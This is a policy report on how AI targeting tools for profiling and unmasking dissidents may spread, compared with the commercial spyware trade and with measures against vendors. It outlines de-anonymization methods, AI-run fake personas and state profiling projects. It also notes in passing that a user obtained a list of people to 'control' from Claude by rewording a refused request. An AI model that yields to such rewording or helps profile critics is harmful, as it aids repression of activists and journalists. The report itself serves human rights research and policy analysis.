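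None of these Webloc functions obviously requires AI. Webloc matters for AI targeting because it supplies data that can connect an unnamed person at a demonstration with an address. AI is more prominent in Tangles, which includes face recognition and software that detects objects and landmarks in photographs. In March 2026 a Hungarian security service bought dozens of Tangles licences but fewer than ten of an extra called "Full AI". The journalism outlet VSquare, which found the purchase, understands that the extra adds face recognition, language processing and automated analysis.

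Hungarian domestic intelligence has used Webloc since at least 2022, and El Salvador's police bought it at the end of 2020. American customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement and city police departments. Austria's Interior Ministry has spent €900,000 on Tangles, according to the Citizen Lab. As in the spyware trade, some sales go through intermediaries. A Mexican reseller supplied El Salvador, and a broker reportedly inflated the price of the Hungarian licences by as much as 100%. The founder of Cobwebs, Omri Timianker, holds an indirect interest in the spyware vendor Quadream.

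There is some evidence that customers used these products to monitor political activity. In 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland. A Cobwebs training manual from that year used profiles of the movement's activists and a journalist as examples, and a 2022 manual explained how to target participants in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought Tangles and Webloc for sex trafficking investigations but also used the system to monitor protests when presidential and vice-presidential candidates visited.

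Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported in 2021 that Cobwebs customers frequently targeted activists, opposition politicians and officials in Hong Kong and Mexico. Cobwebs called the report false and said it did not provide "avatars" (fake online identities). But the company had promoted a product called Lynx for managing "virtual agents", and the proposal to El Salvador's police listed "avatar management" among its functions.

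The Citizen Lab documents Hungary's purchases but no targets. Sources familiar with Hungarian intelligence told VSquare they were worried about the tools being used against opposition figures and journalists. Szabolcs Panyi, who reported the story for VSquare, had his own phone infected with Pegasus in 2019. While he was working on the story, the government announced that it had filed espionage charges against him over a separate investigation into Russian influence.

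The New York company Massive Blue sells Overwatch, which uses AI to run fake personas that talk with people online. It could serve the third step, collecting what people have not made public. 404 Media and Wired reported in April 2025 that American police were paying for it to gather intelligence on suspected traffickers, but also on "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists. Pinal County, Arizona, whose sheriff had also bought Tangles and Webloc, signed a $360,000 contract. Overwatch had not led to any known arrests by the summer of 2024. Undercover officers have long posed as activists, but each can keep up only a limited number of conversations. AI personas would remove that limit if they were convincing, but no published test shows how often people believe they are real.

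A licence is poor evidence of how much an agency uses a tool. Los Angeles police queried their Cobwebs system 136 times in 2022 and 1,319 times in 2023, while an analyst in Pinal County said he had used Cobwebs only a few times. Dallas police say their department does not use Webloc widely.

### Unmasking anonymous accounts

Many critics depend on a pseudonym, so tools that identify the person behind an account would matter more to them than tools that compile a file on someone already known. The Iranian unit in Qom built an identification tool for a messaging service. In the published Chinese cases, users showed interest in such identification but had little success. One user asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and another asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government. OpenAI found that the model returned only public information, which included neither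 the organisers' identities nor the funding sources.

Lermen and colleagues got much further in controlled experiments. Their test on Hacker News measures how well a model can search the open internet for a person. They also studied a problem closer to that of a state with its own files, matching profiles of the same person across two collections. In one version they split Reddit users' posting histories by date and treated the halves as separate accounts, so they knew the right answers and could count every error. A language model extracted clues from each profile, and a search narrowed the candidates. The model then compared the most likely ones and could decline to answer.

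In the best case, this method matched 68% of users, and 90% of its matches were correct. At the same accuracy, the best method without a language model matched almost none. This suggests that the improvement came from interpreting unstructured text, which older matching techniques could not use unless someone first turned it into structured data.

Splitting one person's history in two makes the matching easier, because the same habits and interests appear in both halves, whereas an activist may keep political posts strictly apart from everything else. The method also needs material about the real person to match against, and a government may hold school, employment and police records that researchers do not. For ethical reasons, nobody has published a test on dissidents' accounts with such records, so the success rate in this most important case is unknown.

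### Accuracy and consequences

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an error rate for any operator's selections. Nobody outside the Iranian unit knows how many of the 39 accounts it selected belonged to opponents of the government, or how many opponents it missed. S2T's confidence ratings are not an independent check on accuracy, because they came from the same model that made the judgments.

When a tool searches a whole population for a rare group, even a small error rate can make most of its matches wrong. Suppose a hypothetical city of one million people contains 1,000 critics, and a tool flags 90% of them along with 1% of everybody else. It would flag 900 critics and 9,990 other people, so about eleven out of every twelve matches would be wrong. The 90% accuracy in the matching experiments therefore can't be carried over to a search for critics, where almost everybody the tool examines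 is not a critic.

Errors may not stop an operator from using such a tool. Where courts are independent, a prosecutor has to convince them that the defendant is the right person. An official deciding whom to summon for a "talk" doesn't have to prove that the choice was correct, and a wrongly chosen person may be frightened into silence as effectively as a critic. Poor accuracy would therefore protect dissidents less than it would protect suspects in a criminal trial, and it would expose many more people to coercion.

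There is just as little evidence about what happened to the people selected. Anthropic does not report whether officials summoned or followed any of the ten citizens named for "control". The police user in OpenAI's February case said a young woman in China was arrested and interrogated over a pro-Taiwan tweet, but did not say that AI had found her. In Mali, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented detentions and abductions of opposition figures and journalists, but no published evidence connects any of these cases to Lakana 360.

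Court cases might fill this gap, as Al-Masarir's did for Pegasus, but they have contributed little so far. The Texas Observer contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration attorneys in Texas, where several agencies use Tangles, and none could point to a court record that mentioned it. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that either the software was a waste of money or the police were hiding it from courts and defendants.

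## Forecasting how AI targeting tools will spread

Too few AI targeting operations have come to light for anyone to count them and project a trend, and the spyware record is a guide to AI tools only where the two products resemble each other. A forecaster can use it in five steps:

1. Compare the products on the features that determine who can make, buy and conceal them.
2. Work out which feature produced each pattern in the spyware trade, and keep the pattern only if AI tools share that feature.
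3. Check the remaining patterns against evidence about AI surveillance itself, such as export data and known projects.
4. Estimate what an agency gains for its money, because a large gain may attract governments that never bought older tools.
5. State the forecast together with the events that would show it to be wrong.

### Six features compared

| Feature | Commercial spyware | AI targeting tools |
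|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break in) | Data on the people sought; computing power for very large searches |
| Cost of one more target | About $8,000 in NSO's 2016 proposal | A few dollars for the model, plus staff time |
| Need for a specialist vendor | High | Low for reading and writing, higher for data |
| Traces on the target's device | Often | Usually none |
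| Legitimate uses | Investigating serious crime | Translation, search and most other office work |
| Countries able to supply | Few, with Israel far ahead | Many, though few train the strongest models |

Spyware exploits stop working when phone makers fix the flaws they rely on, whereas a language model that an agency has downloaded keeps working. The agency still needs data about the people it wants to find, but many governments already have plenty. According to Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape*, Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Nicaragua and Uzbekistan almost certainly bought interception technology from Russian vendors. A 2024 reform in Nicaragua also lets the police obtain call logs, messages and locations from phone companies without a court order.

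Computing power can be scarce too. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses leaked files from Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of the system China uses to censor and monitor internet traffic. Geedge's researchers wanted language models to combine location histories, browsing records and social ties into profiles of people deemed "harmful", and to predict what they would do next. In 2024 the researchers discussed "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of the chips that run AI. They then turned towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores facts as links between people, places and things. Benson and Goldstein connect the change to American restrictions on chip exports. The timing fits, but demand for chips was also surging in China, so the restrictions probably explain only part of the shortage.

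Geedge wanted to analyse the traffic of whole populations, which takes far more computing than writing dossiers. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per person on identifying users. At that rate, running the process once for each of Mali's 25 million SIM cards would cost $25 million to $100 million, while running it for 5,000 known activists would cost at most $20,000. A chip shortage may therefore delay population-wide prediction but hardly affect the profiling of people an agency already knows about.

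AI targeting leaves few traces, so published cases will lag behind actual use by more than they did for spyware. Harrison and Wisniak point out that technology companies disclose so little that outsiders struggle to tell whether AI played any part in a case of repression. Targeting is even easier to hide when the same model has ordinary uses. A ministry can install a model to translate foreign news and start using it to compile dossiers the next day, without a new contract for a journalist to find.

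### Who buys AI surveillance

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled the best data on demand in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started with a 2019 Carnegie Endowment bibliography, searched company websites and news reports for further sales, and had people verify the entries. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. The technology is mainly facial recognition, often as part of "smart city" camera networks. China had 250 export deals and the United States 215.

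Beraja and colleagues limited their statistical analysis to the 100 largest economies. They used trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, as a baseline to separate a country's strength in surveillance AI from its general strength as an exporter. China was 47 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country than would be expected from its other advanced exports and the pattern among other exporters.

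Measured against the same baseline, autocracies and weak democracies were also 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI. The standard error is about 10 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such difference.

Unrest seems to lead governments to buy surveillance AI sooner. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Beraja and colleagues found no such increase in the years before or after, in mature democracies, or in imports from the United States. Imports of Chinese arms followed a similar pattern, which suggests that governments buy surveillance as part of a wider crackdown. These estimates are only borderline statistically significant, and the measure of unrest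 is broad, counting news reports of threats, demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

Of the 21 of these countries that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. This is poor evidence that the technology kept anyone in power, because the numbers are small and a government that is already becoming more repressive would probably buy more cameras anyway.

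The data come from public announcements, so they exclude secret sales. They also end in 2021, before language models were widely used. And a camera network needs hardware and installers that a language model does not. The study is therefore better evidence of which governments want AI surveillance than of how they will obtain language models.

### Which spyware patterns should carry over

Unrest should also raise demand for AI targeting tools, because that demand depends on the buyer's situation and hardly at all on the product. The trade data support this better than the spyware record, which offers only scattered examples, such as the hacking of the Belgrade rector who backed student protesters.

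Democracies will probably use AI targeting tools too, as they have used spyware. They made up a large minority of the buyers in Feldstein and Kot's inventory, and in the data of Beraja and colleagues mature democracies averaged 18 surveillance AI deals each, compared with 8.5 for other countries, partly because they are richer. CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society* reports that authorities in Hungary, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have used facial recognition at protests, and cites a Brazilian monitoring project that has documented 535 facial recognition schemes in the country. Few of these deployments target dissidents, but they put in place equipment, databases and trained staff that a later government can use against its critics.

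Resale through intermediaries will probably continue wherever there is a product to resell. Pakistan's national firewall, first installed in 2019, originally used equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine. It now uses Geedge's technology, which a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation shipped to the country, according to Amnesty findings that Recorded Future cites. AI may also make it easier to become an intermediary, because a two-person firm can use it to produce the paperwork of a much larger one. Anthropic found that the operator who tracked Uyghurs in Syria, probably a contractor, used Claude to draft tenders and brochures offering surveillance platforms to Chinese government offices.

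Staff will start new firms too, perhaps more often than in the spyware trade, because a profiling firm needs competent programmers and a customer, while a spyware firm needs people who can find flaws in phones, and few people can. In China, the state research system deliberately creates some new firms. Benson and Goldstein describe how the Chinese Academy of Sciences develops researchers and then spins off companies, including Geedge and GoLaxy, a firm that profiles social media users and engages them through AI personas.

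Of the patterns seen with spyware, governments' dependence on a few vendors is the least likely to carry over to AI targeting, because downloaded models do not stop working when software is patched, as exploits do. Governments may still come to depend, to a lesser degree, on companies that sell data. A government has school and tax records on people at home but little on the daily movements of exiles, so to track exiles it may need something like Webloc's location data. Pressure on data sellers could therefore matter more for exiles than for critics at home.

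### Build, buy or simply use

Russia's security service, the FSB, tried to build its own AI targeting tool, called Pauk ("spider"). IStories' *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026) reconstructs the project from files that hackers took from a contractor in December 2025. The intended user was almost certainly the FSB's Second Service, the main unit responsible for suppressing opposition. An FSB military unit hired Kvant, a research institute under the FSB, and Kvant passed the work to Mikord, a little-known company in Kazan, which began work in the spring of 2024.

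Pauk, an AI tool planned by Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), was supposed to collect news from selected websites and Telegram channels and help duty officers assemble a daily digest for their superiors. The other half of the plan, which was closer to targeting, was a chatbot that officers would question on a network with no internet connection. It would run Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports that the chatbot would have drawn on scans and internal summaries as well as approved news. According to the documents, an answer about a "person of interest" might include a date of birth, phone number and licence plate. The FSB expected 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later.

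Mikord stopped work in the autumn of 2025, when the first phase was due. A source familiar with the project told IStories that the company could not deliver, and a specialist who read the files thought it lacked experience with language models. Neither blamed the model. The Second Service's digests indicate that it already searched the news with a commercial monitoring product from the Russian company Kribrum. Kvant had also bought a commercial product earlier, paying to license Hacking Team's spyware for several years. The Russian customers said they wanted it only for learning.

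The operators whom Anthropic caught took a shorter route. The Chinese state security bureau that wrote its own manual for using AI had no contractor to manage and no closed network to fill with secret records. The closest case to Pauk is Mali's Lakana 360. It also draws on state data, and a single consultant got it deployed. Pauk's failure is therefore weak evidence that such systems are too hard for a small contractor, especially since Mikord began in 2024, when coding assistants were much less capable.

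These cases do not show how often such projects succeed. Pauk became public only because someone hacked Mikord, and most abandoned projects are never leaked. Anthropic publishes what it considers the most notable misuse, which overrepresents operators who made some progress.

The most likely outcome is a mixture of using general-purpose models, buying products and building tools. Agencies will use general-purpose models straight away for reading, translating and writing, and will keep buying products that come with data or with connections to other systems. They will build their own tools when they want to search secret files that they cannot show to an outside company, and some of those projects will collapse as Pauk did. Governments with weak administrations will therefore get cheap dossiers well before they get an integrated system.

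### What a fixed budget can do

Suppose an agency has $2.3 million to spend in one year. At NSO's 2016 prices, that would cover spyware for 110 phones, including setup and maintenance. The agency could instead hire analysts to compile profiles by hand, or set up an AI system and have a person check the profiles it produces. The salaries, working times and setup costs below are hypothetical. The model costs are based on the experiments, and everyone works 220 eight-hour days a year.

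| | High costs | Central case | Low costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware price | Double the 2016 price | 2016 price | 2016 price, each licence moved to a new phone every three months |
| Cost of one analyst per year | $100,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Time per profile by hand | 10 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Setup of AI system | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Model cost per profile | $4 | $4 | $1 |
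| Human check per AI profile | 1 day | 30 minutes | None |
| **People reached with spyware** | 0 | 110 | 440 |
| **People profiled by analysts** | 500 | 3,400 | 20,000 |
| **People profiled with AI** | 1,700 | 99,000 | 1.8 million |

In the central AI estimate, $1.8 million remains after setup. Each profile costs $18.20, about $14.20 for half an hour of an analyst's time and $4 for the model, so the money pays for roughly 99,000 profiles, 29 times as many as analysts produce by hand. With high costs, the advantage shrinks to a factor of about three. An agency that spent the whole budget on its own version of Pauk would have profiled nobody, so the advantage disappears if the project fails.

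The time spent checking each profile affects the estimate more than the model's price. The central figure of 99,000 would fall to 33,000 if the model cost $40 per profile instead of $4, and to 7,800 if each check took a full day instead of half an hour. An agency that tolerates mistakes can therefore profile many times more people than one that must be accurate. As a rough comparison, one person reviewing 2,000 investigations a month at the Chinese religious affairs office would have a little over four minutes for each.

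The spyware row covers something different because it includes the targets' private messages, and the table omits the cost of reading them. An agency that could afford both methods would probably use profiles to choose which 110 people to hack.

An agency could not act on 99,000 profiles. Summoning each person for a "talk" would occupy 450 officers for a year if each talk took one officer a working day. When profiling is cheap, the main limit is an agency's capacity to act against the people it has profiled, and few tools on sale address that. The number of people a state watches could therefore rise much faster than the number it arrests or threatens, with officials choosing whom to threaten from a far longer list.

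### The case against the analogy

A sceptic can argue that spyware is the wrong precedent altogether. Pegasus is a specialised tool, and a customer has to find the money, sign a contract and hide the purchase. A language model is a general-purpose tool, like a spreadsheet. The police academy student who asked Claude for a list of people to "control" needed only an account and a reworded request. If an agency can start without buying anything, then evidence about vendors, brokers, prices and numbers of buyers covers stages that AI adoption skips. Similarly, an anonymous interviewee told CIVICUS that governments don't need expensive tools to follow what people say online, because readily available data mining tools are enough. On this view, a forecaster relying on the spyware record would expect slow, visible adoption through a chain of sellers, when adoption may already be widespread and mostly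 invisible.

The sceptic is largely right about supply, so the forecast should drop the assumption that AI targeting tools will depend on a few vendors. The sceptic's argument is weaker on demand. Facial recognition has many more ordinary uses and suppliers than spyware, yet Beraja and colleagues' collection of deals still shows autocracies buying more of it from China during unrest. Governments that want to watch their critics seem to behave similarly whichever tool is available.

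Agencies have also kept buying from vendors. Hungary bought dozens of Tangles licences in March 2026, when general-purpose models could already summarise a person's public posts. Vendors supply data access, regular updates and technical support, which may explain the purchase, but habit may explain it equally well. If agencies let such contracts lapse over the next few years, the sceptic's case will be much stronger.

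Police databases may resemble AI tools more closely than spyware does, but they never produced anything like the infected phones that let outsiders confirm who spyware's victims were. The spyware record is worth using for its evidence on targets, even where its evidence on sellers no longer applies.

### The forecast and how to test it

Recorded Future rates digital surveillance risk in 193 countries. It places 31 in its two highest categories and finds that another 55 frequently use less advanced tools against dissent. These 86 governments already watch their critics, so they have a motive to adopt AI targeting tools. The 55 stand to gain most, since cheap profiling would be a large improvement on what they have. By the end of 2028, at least one agency in most of the 86 countries will probably be using AI to profile critics. Spyware took about a decade to reach a similar number of countries.

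The forecast gains support if AI companies report operators in poorer countries with little history of buying expensive spyware, as in Mali. If companies search more widely and still find mainly Chinese and Iranian operators, adoption is probably slower than forecast. A lack of reports from a country is weak evidence that its agencies aren't using these tools, because developers can't monitor models that agencies run on their own computers.

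Contracts and leaks will show whether agencies have become less dependent on vendors. Evidence of many small suppliers, or of agencies running open-weight models with local contractors, would confirm that they have. If the same few companies keep appearing, as FinFisher, Hacking Team and NSO did, the forecast is wrong on this point and measures aimed at vendors would remain more effective than expected. Leaks that reveal mostly abandoned projects would mean that agencies are held back by a lack of administrative skill, which no model developer controls.

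The timing of purchases also matters. If surveillance contracts or sudden arms orders cluster in years of protest, the demand pattern from 2008 to 2021 still holds. If agencies acquire AI steadily regardless of protests, unrest will be a poor warning sign. Even if the pattern holds now, unrest may become a poor warning sign as AI models become ordinary office equipment.

The hardest prediction to check is that cheap profiling will lead governments to target more little-known people. Asylum claims, court files and interviews with people the police have summoned could show what share of targets had only a few dozen followers, and whether that share is growing. If the targets are still mainly well-known organisers in 2028, lower costs will have changed little about whom governments pursue.

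## How to tell whether a measure constrained a vendor

How far AI targeting tools spread will depend partly on what governments, courts and technology companies do to hinder the firms that sell them. Spyware vendors have faced such measures for more than a decade. Judging whether those measures worked requires a definition of success, because a measure can ruin a company without protecting any dissidents.

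### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Evidence for it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's costs rise | Legal bills, departing staff, dearer exploits | Customers may simply pay more |
| The vendor loses customers or markets | Cancelled contracts, refused licences | Customers may buy the same product through a reseller |
| The vendor closes | Insolvency filing, dismissals | Staff and code can move to another firm |
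| Governments lose the capability | Agencies stop infecting phones with any product | An agency may still buy the service from an ally |
| Fewer people are targeted | A falling infection rate among people tested the same way each year | Officials may be hacking people nobody tests |

A measure that damages a vendor's finances may not stop customers from using its spyware, and stopping one vendor may not end the surveillance of a target. Feldstein and Kot wrote in 2023 that American blacklisting had driven NSO to the verge of bankruptcy, yet operators were still using its Pegasus spyware in 2026 to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade. Egyptian operators had Pegasus and Predator on Ayman Nour's phone at the same time, so closing either vendor alone would have left him under surveillance.

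The outcomes don't have to occur in this order either. When Apple fixes a flaw, operators may lose access to iPhones for some weeks while their vendor stays in business. A newly elected government may stop hacking the opposition even though no measure has affected the vendor.

A fall in targeting would help dissidents most, but it is the hardest outcome to observe. Campaigners and officials most often point to vendor closures, which are easy to see.

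### Why the outcomes are hard to measure

Counts of spyware victims and operators rise when researchers get better at finding them. In 2014 hackers published customer data from FinFisher. A year later, Citizen Lab's *Pay No Attention to the Server Behind the Proxy* (2015) identified 33 likely government users of its spyware in 32 countries, including 16 countries where there had been no earlier evidence of it. The researchers had meanwhile found a way to trace the hidden servers from which agencies ran FinFisher. Their results are good evidence that the company survived the leak, but not that its customer base grew. Later counts could have fallen even if use had not, because over time fewer FinFisher servers displayed the web pages that revealed them.

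Suppose operators hack 1,000 activists in one year, and laboratories examine 1% of their phones and find ten victims. The next year operators hack 600, but laboratories examine 5% and find 30. The published number of victims triples even though hacking falls by 40%. Testing the same group with the same method every year would avoid this error, unless the spyware had become better at hiding its traces.

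Revenue is also hard to track because vendors rarely publish it. Outsiders learn about it mainly from leaks, lawsuits and insolvencies, which over-represent firms already in trouble.

Even a clear decline after a measure may have another cause. Governments tend to act against a vendor after a scandal, when its customers may already be leaving, and they often take several measures within months of each other. The Atlantic Council's 2024 map included only 49 vendors, which differ in their products, home countries and customers, so it is hard to find a similar firm that escaped the measure for comparison. It still helps to check whether the decline began before the measure and whether vendors that the measure did not affect also declined.

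### Hacking Team

The July 2015 leak of Hacking Team's internal data showed that the company had taken some care to stay within the law. According to The Intercept (2015), it relied on regular reports from the law firm Bird & Bird about where it could legally sell. The reports also summarized human rights groups' concerns about many of its clients, but did not assess those concerns legally. The leak hurt the company by making its source code and customer list public. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company had to seek approval for each sale outside the European Union.

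Hacking Team carried on for three more years, until the businessman Paolo Lezzi took it over in 2019 and merged it into a new company, Memento Labs. Lezzi told Vice that Memento would keep Hacking Team's customers, and that he had never met the Saudi investors who owned 20% of it. BREAKERMAG's *New Owner's Plan for Hacking Team* (2019) reported that some former managers had by then gone to work for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Other key employees also left, which slowed work on the new products that Memento needed to compete with NSO. A former employee told the journalist Franceschi-Bicchierai that Memento was still selling Hacking Team's old product, barely updated, and Lezzi admitted that the year had been tough.

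Memento recovered enough to build a new product. In 2025, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported on its research site, Securelist, that it had found Memento's Dante spyware while investigating a hacking group that had attacked organizations in Russia and Belarus. Kaspersky had traced the group's malware back to 2022. It could not determine who had commissioned the attacks, according to The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems*, but Memento's chief executive confirmed that a government customer had been caught using the spyware.

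Hacking Team lost staff and won few new clients, but its successor could still equip at least one government a decade after the leak. The leak probably did the most damage, since it came first and exposed the source code. The effect of the licence decision can't be separated from the effects of the leak and of competition from NSO, which was selling a better product by then. Regulators can't copy the leak, because it was a crime committed by outsiders.

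### FinFisher

FinFisher survived several setbacks before it closed. Gamma's FinFisher unit dissolved in 2014, but German companies went on selling the spyware. That December, Munich prosecutors declined to investigate Gamma's employees after a complaint by two human rights groups, according to Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker*.

From 2015, companies needed a licence to export spyware from the European Union. Germany issued none, as ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023) points out, yet up-to-date versions of FinFisher's spyware kept appearing in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey. Counting licences would therefore have wrongly suggested that exports had stopped. Prosecutors later said that FinFisher's managers had never applied for a licence, Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023) reported.

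In 2017 FinFisher's spyware turned up on a fake website for the Turkish opposition movement. Four organizations filed a criminal complaint in July 2019, and in October 2020 investigators searched 15 homes and business premises connected with the company. FinFisher, which denied supplying Turkey or breaking export law, filed for insolvency with two related firms in early February 2022. By then its staff had left and it had given up its Munich offices. Prosecutors charged four managers in May 2023, but according to EDRi's *Predatorgate*, published in 2026, FinFisher's shutdown had not led to any criminal convictions of its executives.

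The investigation is the most likely cause of FinFisher's closure, though accounts of the final weeks differ. *Illegal Spyware Exports*, by GFF, a German civil liberties group that helped bring the complaint, reports that the company's bank accounts were seized before it became insolvent. A prosecutors' spokesperson told Bloomberg that they had ordered the seizure of FinFisher's assets but that the insolvency had prevented it. Prosecutors may have frozen the accounts and then been unable to confiscate the money, which would explain the discrepancy. Either way, they were pursuing the company's money, which the earlier leak and bad publicity had threatened less directly.

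Of these three cases, FinFisher's closure is the best evidence that a legal measure can shut a vendor down. The closure came two years and seven months after the complaint, and about a decade after the first reports that Bahrain's government had used the spyware on activists. It is unclear where the engineers went. Customers still had other suppliers, including NSO, and the insolvency does not show that Turkey stopped monitoring its opposition.

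### Quadream

Quadream sold iPhone spyware called Reign. On 11 April 2023, the Citizen Lab and Microsoft published research that identified victims among journalists, opposition politicians and aid or advocacy workers. The Citizen Lab also traced Quadream systems to ten countries, including Hungary, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Within about a week, Calcalist's *Offensive cyber company QuaDream shutting down amidst spyware accusations* reported that the company had called all its employees to pre-dismissal hearings.

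The Citizen Lab's research is unlikely to have brought down the spyware firm Quadream on its own. Hackread's *QuaDream, Israeli iPhone hacking spyware firm, to shut down* quotes Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who wrote that the Citizen Lab had taken the company out "with a single shot". But Calcalist's sources said that Quadream had already been in difficulty for months, and that only two people were believed to be left in its offices, looking after the equipment. They described the research as the last nail in its coffin.

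Quadream had lost whole teams to competitors while Israel, under American pressure, restricted spyware sales, according to The New Arab's *Israeli spyware maker QuaDream, iPhone hacking specialist, to close down* (2023), which cites the newspaper Haaretz. Hackread names Nemesis and Cognyte's cyberattack unit among other Israeli operations reportedly closing, and NSO had laid off 150 people the previous summer. Since firms outside the April report were also in trouble, an industry-wide cause in Israel probably mattered more to Quadream than its own exposure did. The most plausible cause is tighter Israeli licensing, though a general shortage of sales would look much the same from outside.

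The teams that left QuaDream took their skills to rivals, and its board was trying to sell the company's intellectual property. In *Cyberweapons Manufacturer QuaDream Shuts Down* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he did not know whether the company had sold its products before closing, but presumed that it had or would. Several of its customers also had an alternative, since Hungary, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates had all bought Pegasus. The Saudi activist Yahya Assiri alleges in an English lawsuit that both Pegasus and QuaDream's spyware infected his devices.

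### Displacement

Displacement occurs when a measure stops one vendor and its customers or staff move to another. Feldstein and Kot argue that it explains why the industry has survived so many scandals, because strong government demand gives other suppliers a financial reason to replace any firm that fails. Their inventory shows buyers moving from FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO, Candiru and Cytrox, the Intellexa group company that developed Predator. They expect that closing most of the leading vendors would push business towards small firms and hackers for hire. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organization based in Lebanon, also observes that governments kept getting caught with spyware despite the notoriety of Pegasus.

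The inventory is weaker evidence of displacement than it appears. FinFisher closed in 2022, but NSO's customers had been selecting phone numbers since 2016. Most of the move to NSO therefore happened while FinFisher was in business, presumably because Pegasus was better at breaking into modern phones. Buyers would probably have switched even if prosecutors had not acted against FinFisher. Better evidence would show what individual agencies bought after their vendor closed, how long the purchase took, and whether the new tool worked as well.

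Even when displacement is complete, the operator loses money and time. At NSO's 2016 prices, an agency that had paid $1.95 million to spy on 110 phones would have to pay a rival roughly the same again. If the replacement took six months to buy and install, the agency would lose the equivalent of watching 55 phones for a year. The delay would matter most if it covered an election or a wave of protests. Hacking Team's successor spent at least a year selling an outdated product, and people whom a better product would have exposed were safer during that time.

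Replacement spyware may also be less capable. Feldstein and Kot accept that it would be a gain if regulation left Egypt or the United Arab Emirates with only crude spyware from small firms. A cautious activist has some protection against such tools. But they share code, which makes attacks harder to attribute, so a fall in documented abuse might only reflect worse attribution.

Displacement reduces the value of closing a vendor but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining value depends on how long a replacement takes, how much it costs and how good it is, and nobody has measured all three for any of these companies.

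### What changes for AI targeting tools

The closure of an AI vendor would be even weaker evidence that governments had lost the capability, because a system built on a downloaded model can outlast its supplier, as Lakana 360 did in Mali. Products that depend on fresh data are an exception. A customer cut off from Webloc's location records would soon be unable to see where people had been that week.

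Displacement should also be quicker with profiling vendors, because their replacements do not need the rare skills that Quadream's teams took to its rivals. A measure against one profiling vendor would probably also have to cover its data suppliers to delay its customers for long.

The number of people targeted will be the hardest outcome to track, because there are no infected phones to examine. Reports by AI developers have the same weakness as counts of spyware victims, since a company that searches its users' requests more thoroughly will find more misuse. Researchers could survey members of the same exile communities every year, starting before a measure takes effect, and ask whether officials had confronted them or their relatives with details from their posts. They could then compare communities whose governments lost a supplier with those whose governments did not. The survey would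 miss people who never learn that they are being watched, but it would record coercion whichever tool officials used.

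## Export licensing

A licensing system can stop a sale of spyware before the buyer uses the software. It also creates a government record of the vendor, the buyer and the product, and it allows prosecutors to charge vendors that export without applying for a licence, as in the FinFisher case. How much it protects dissidents depends on which products the rules cover and how officials handle applications.

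### How officials decide

Governments keep control lists of goods, software and technology that companies may export only with a licence. The entries describe technical features, so a product that lacks one of the listed features needs no licence, even if it does much the same job. Some governments therefore add a catch-all clause, which requires a licence for an unlisted item that is likely to be used for repression.

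*Export Controls and Spyware*, a study by Bromley and Maletta (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists what an application should contain: the product and its performance, the quantity and value, the exporter, the purchaser, the end-user if different, and the intended use. Officials then have to predict what the buyer will do. They can refuse, approve, or approve with limits on who may use the product and how. Such limits are difficult to check once the software is running inside a foreign intelligence agency.

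It is harder to predict whether surveillance tools will contribute to human rights abuses than whether weapons will. Spyware doesn't injure anyone by itself, but it can help police decide whom to arrest and where to find them. In many countries a company can challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to show that the export risked contributing to a serious violation of human rights. Since 2015, Swiss officials have refused licences for internet and mobile surveillance goods if they have "reason to believe" that the final recipient will use them for repression, a standard that makes refusals easier to defend. In April 2025 the European Union (EU) extended its common rules on arms exports, which already covered items a buyer might use to commit repression, to items that might "facilitate" it.

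### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The main international control list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that has coordinated export controls on weapons and dual-use items (those with civilian and military uses) since 1996. Members change the list only by consensus. Each country then has to write the changes into its own law, and decides for itself which licences to grant.

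Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, recounts how members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two entries to its control list in 2013 in response to the scandals of the Arab Spring. One covers systems that monitor internet traffic. The other covers systems that create, deliver and control "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences to extract or change data.

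The EU adopted both entries fairly quickly. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to do the same in 2015, but technology companies and security researchers objected to the part on intrusion software. Security firms look for weaknesses in their clients' networks by breaking into them, with permission, using tools that resemble an attacker's. Researchers also send details of newly found flaws across borders so that manufacturers can fix them. The critics feared that licence requirements would hamper this work. The government dropped the proposal the same year and went back to the other members, who agreed exemptions in 2016 and 2017 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The United States adopted the amended controls in 2021, eight years after the original decision.

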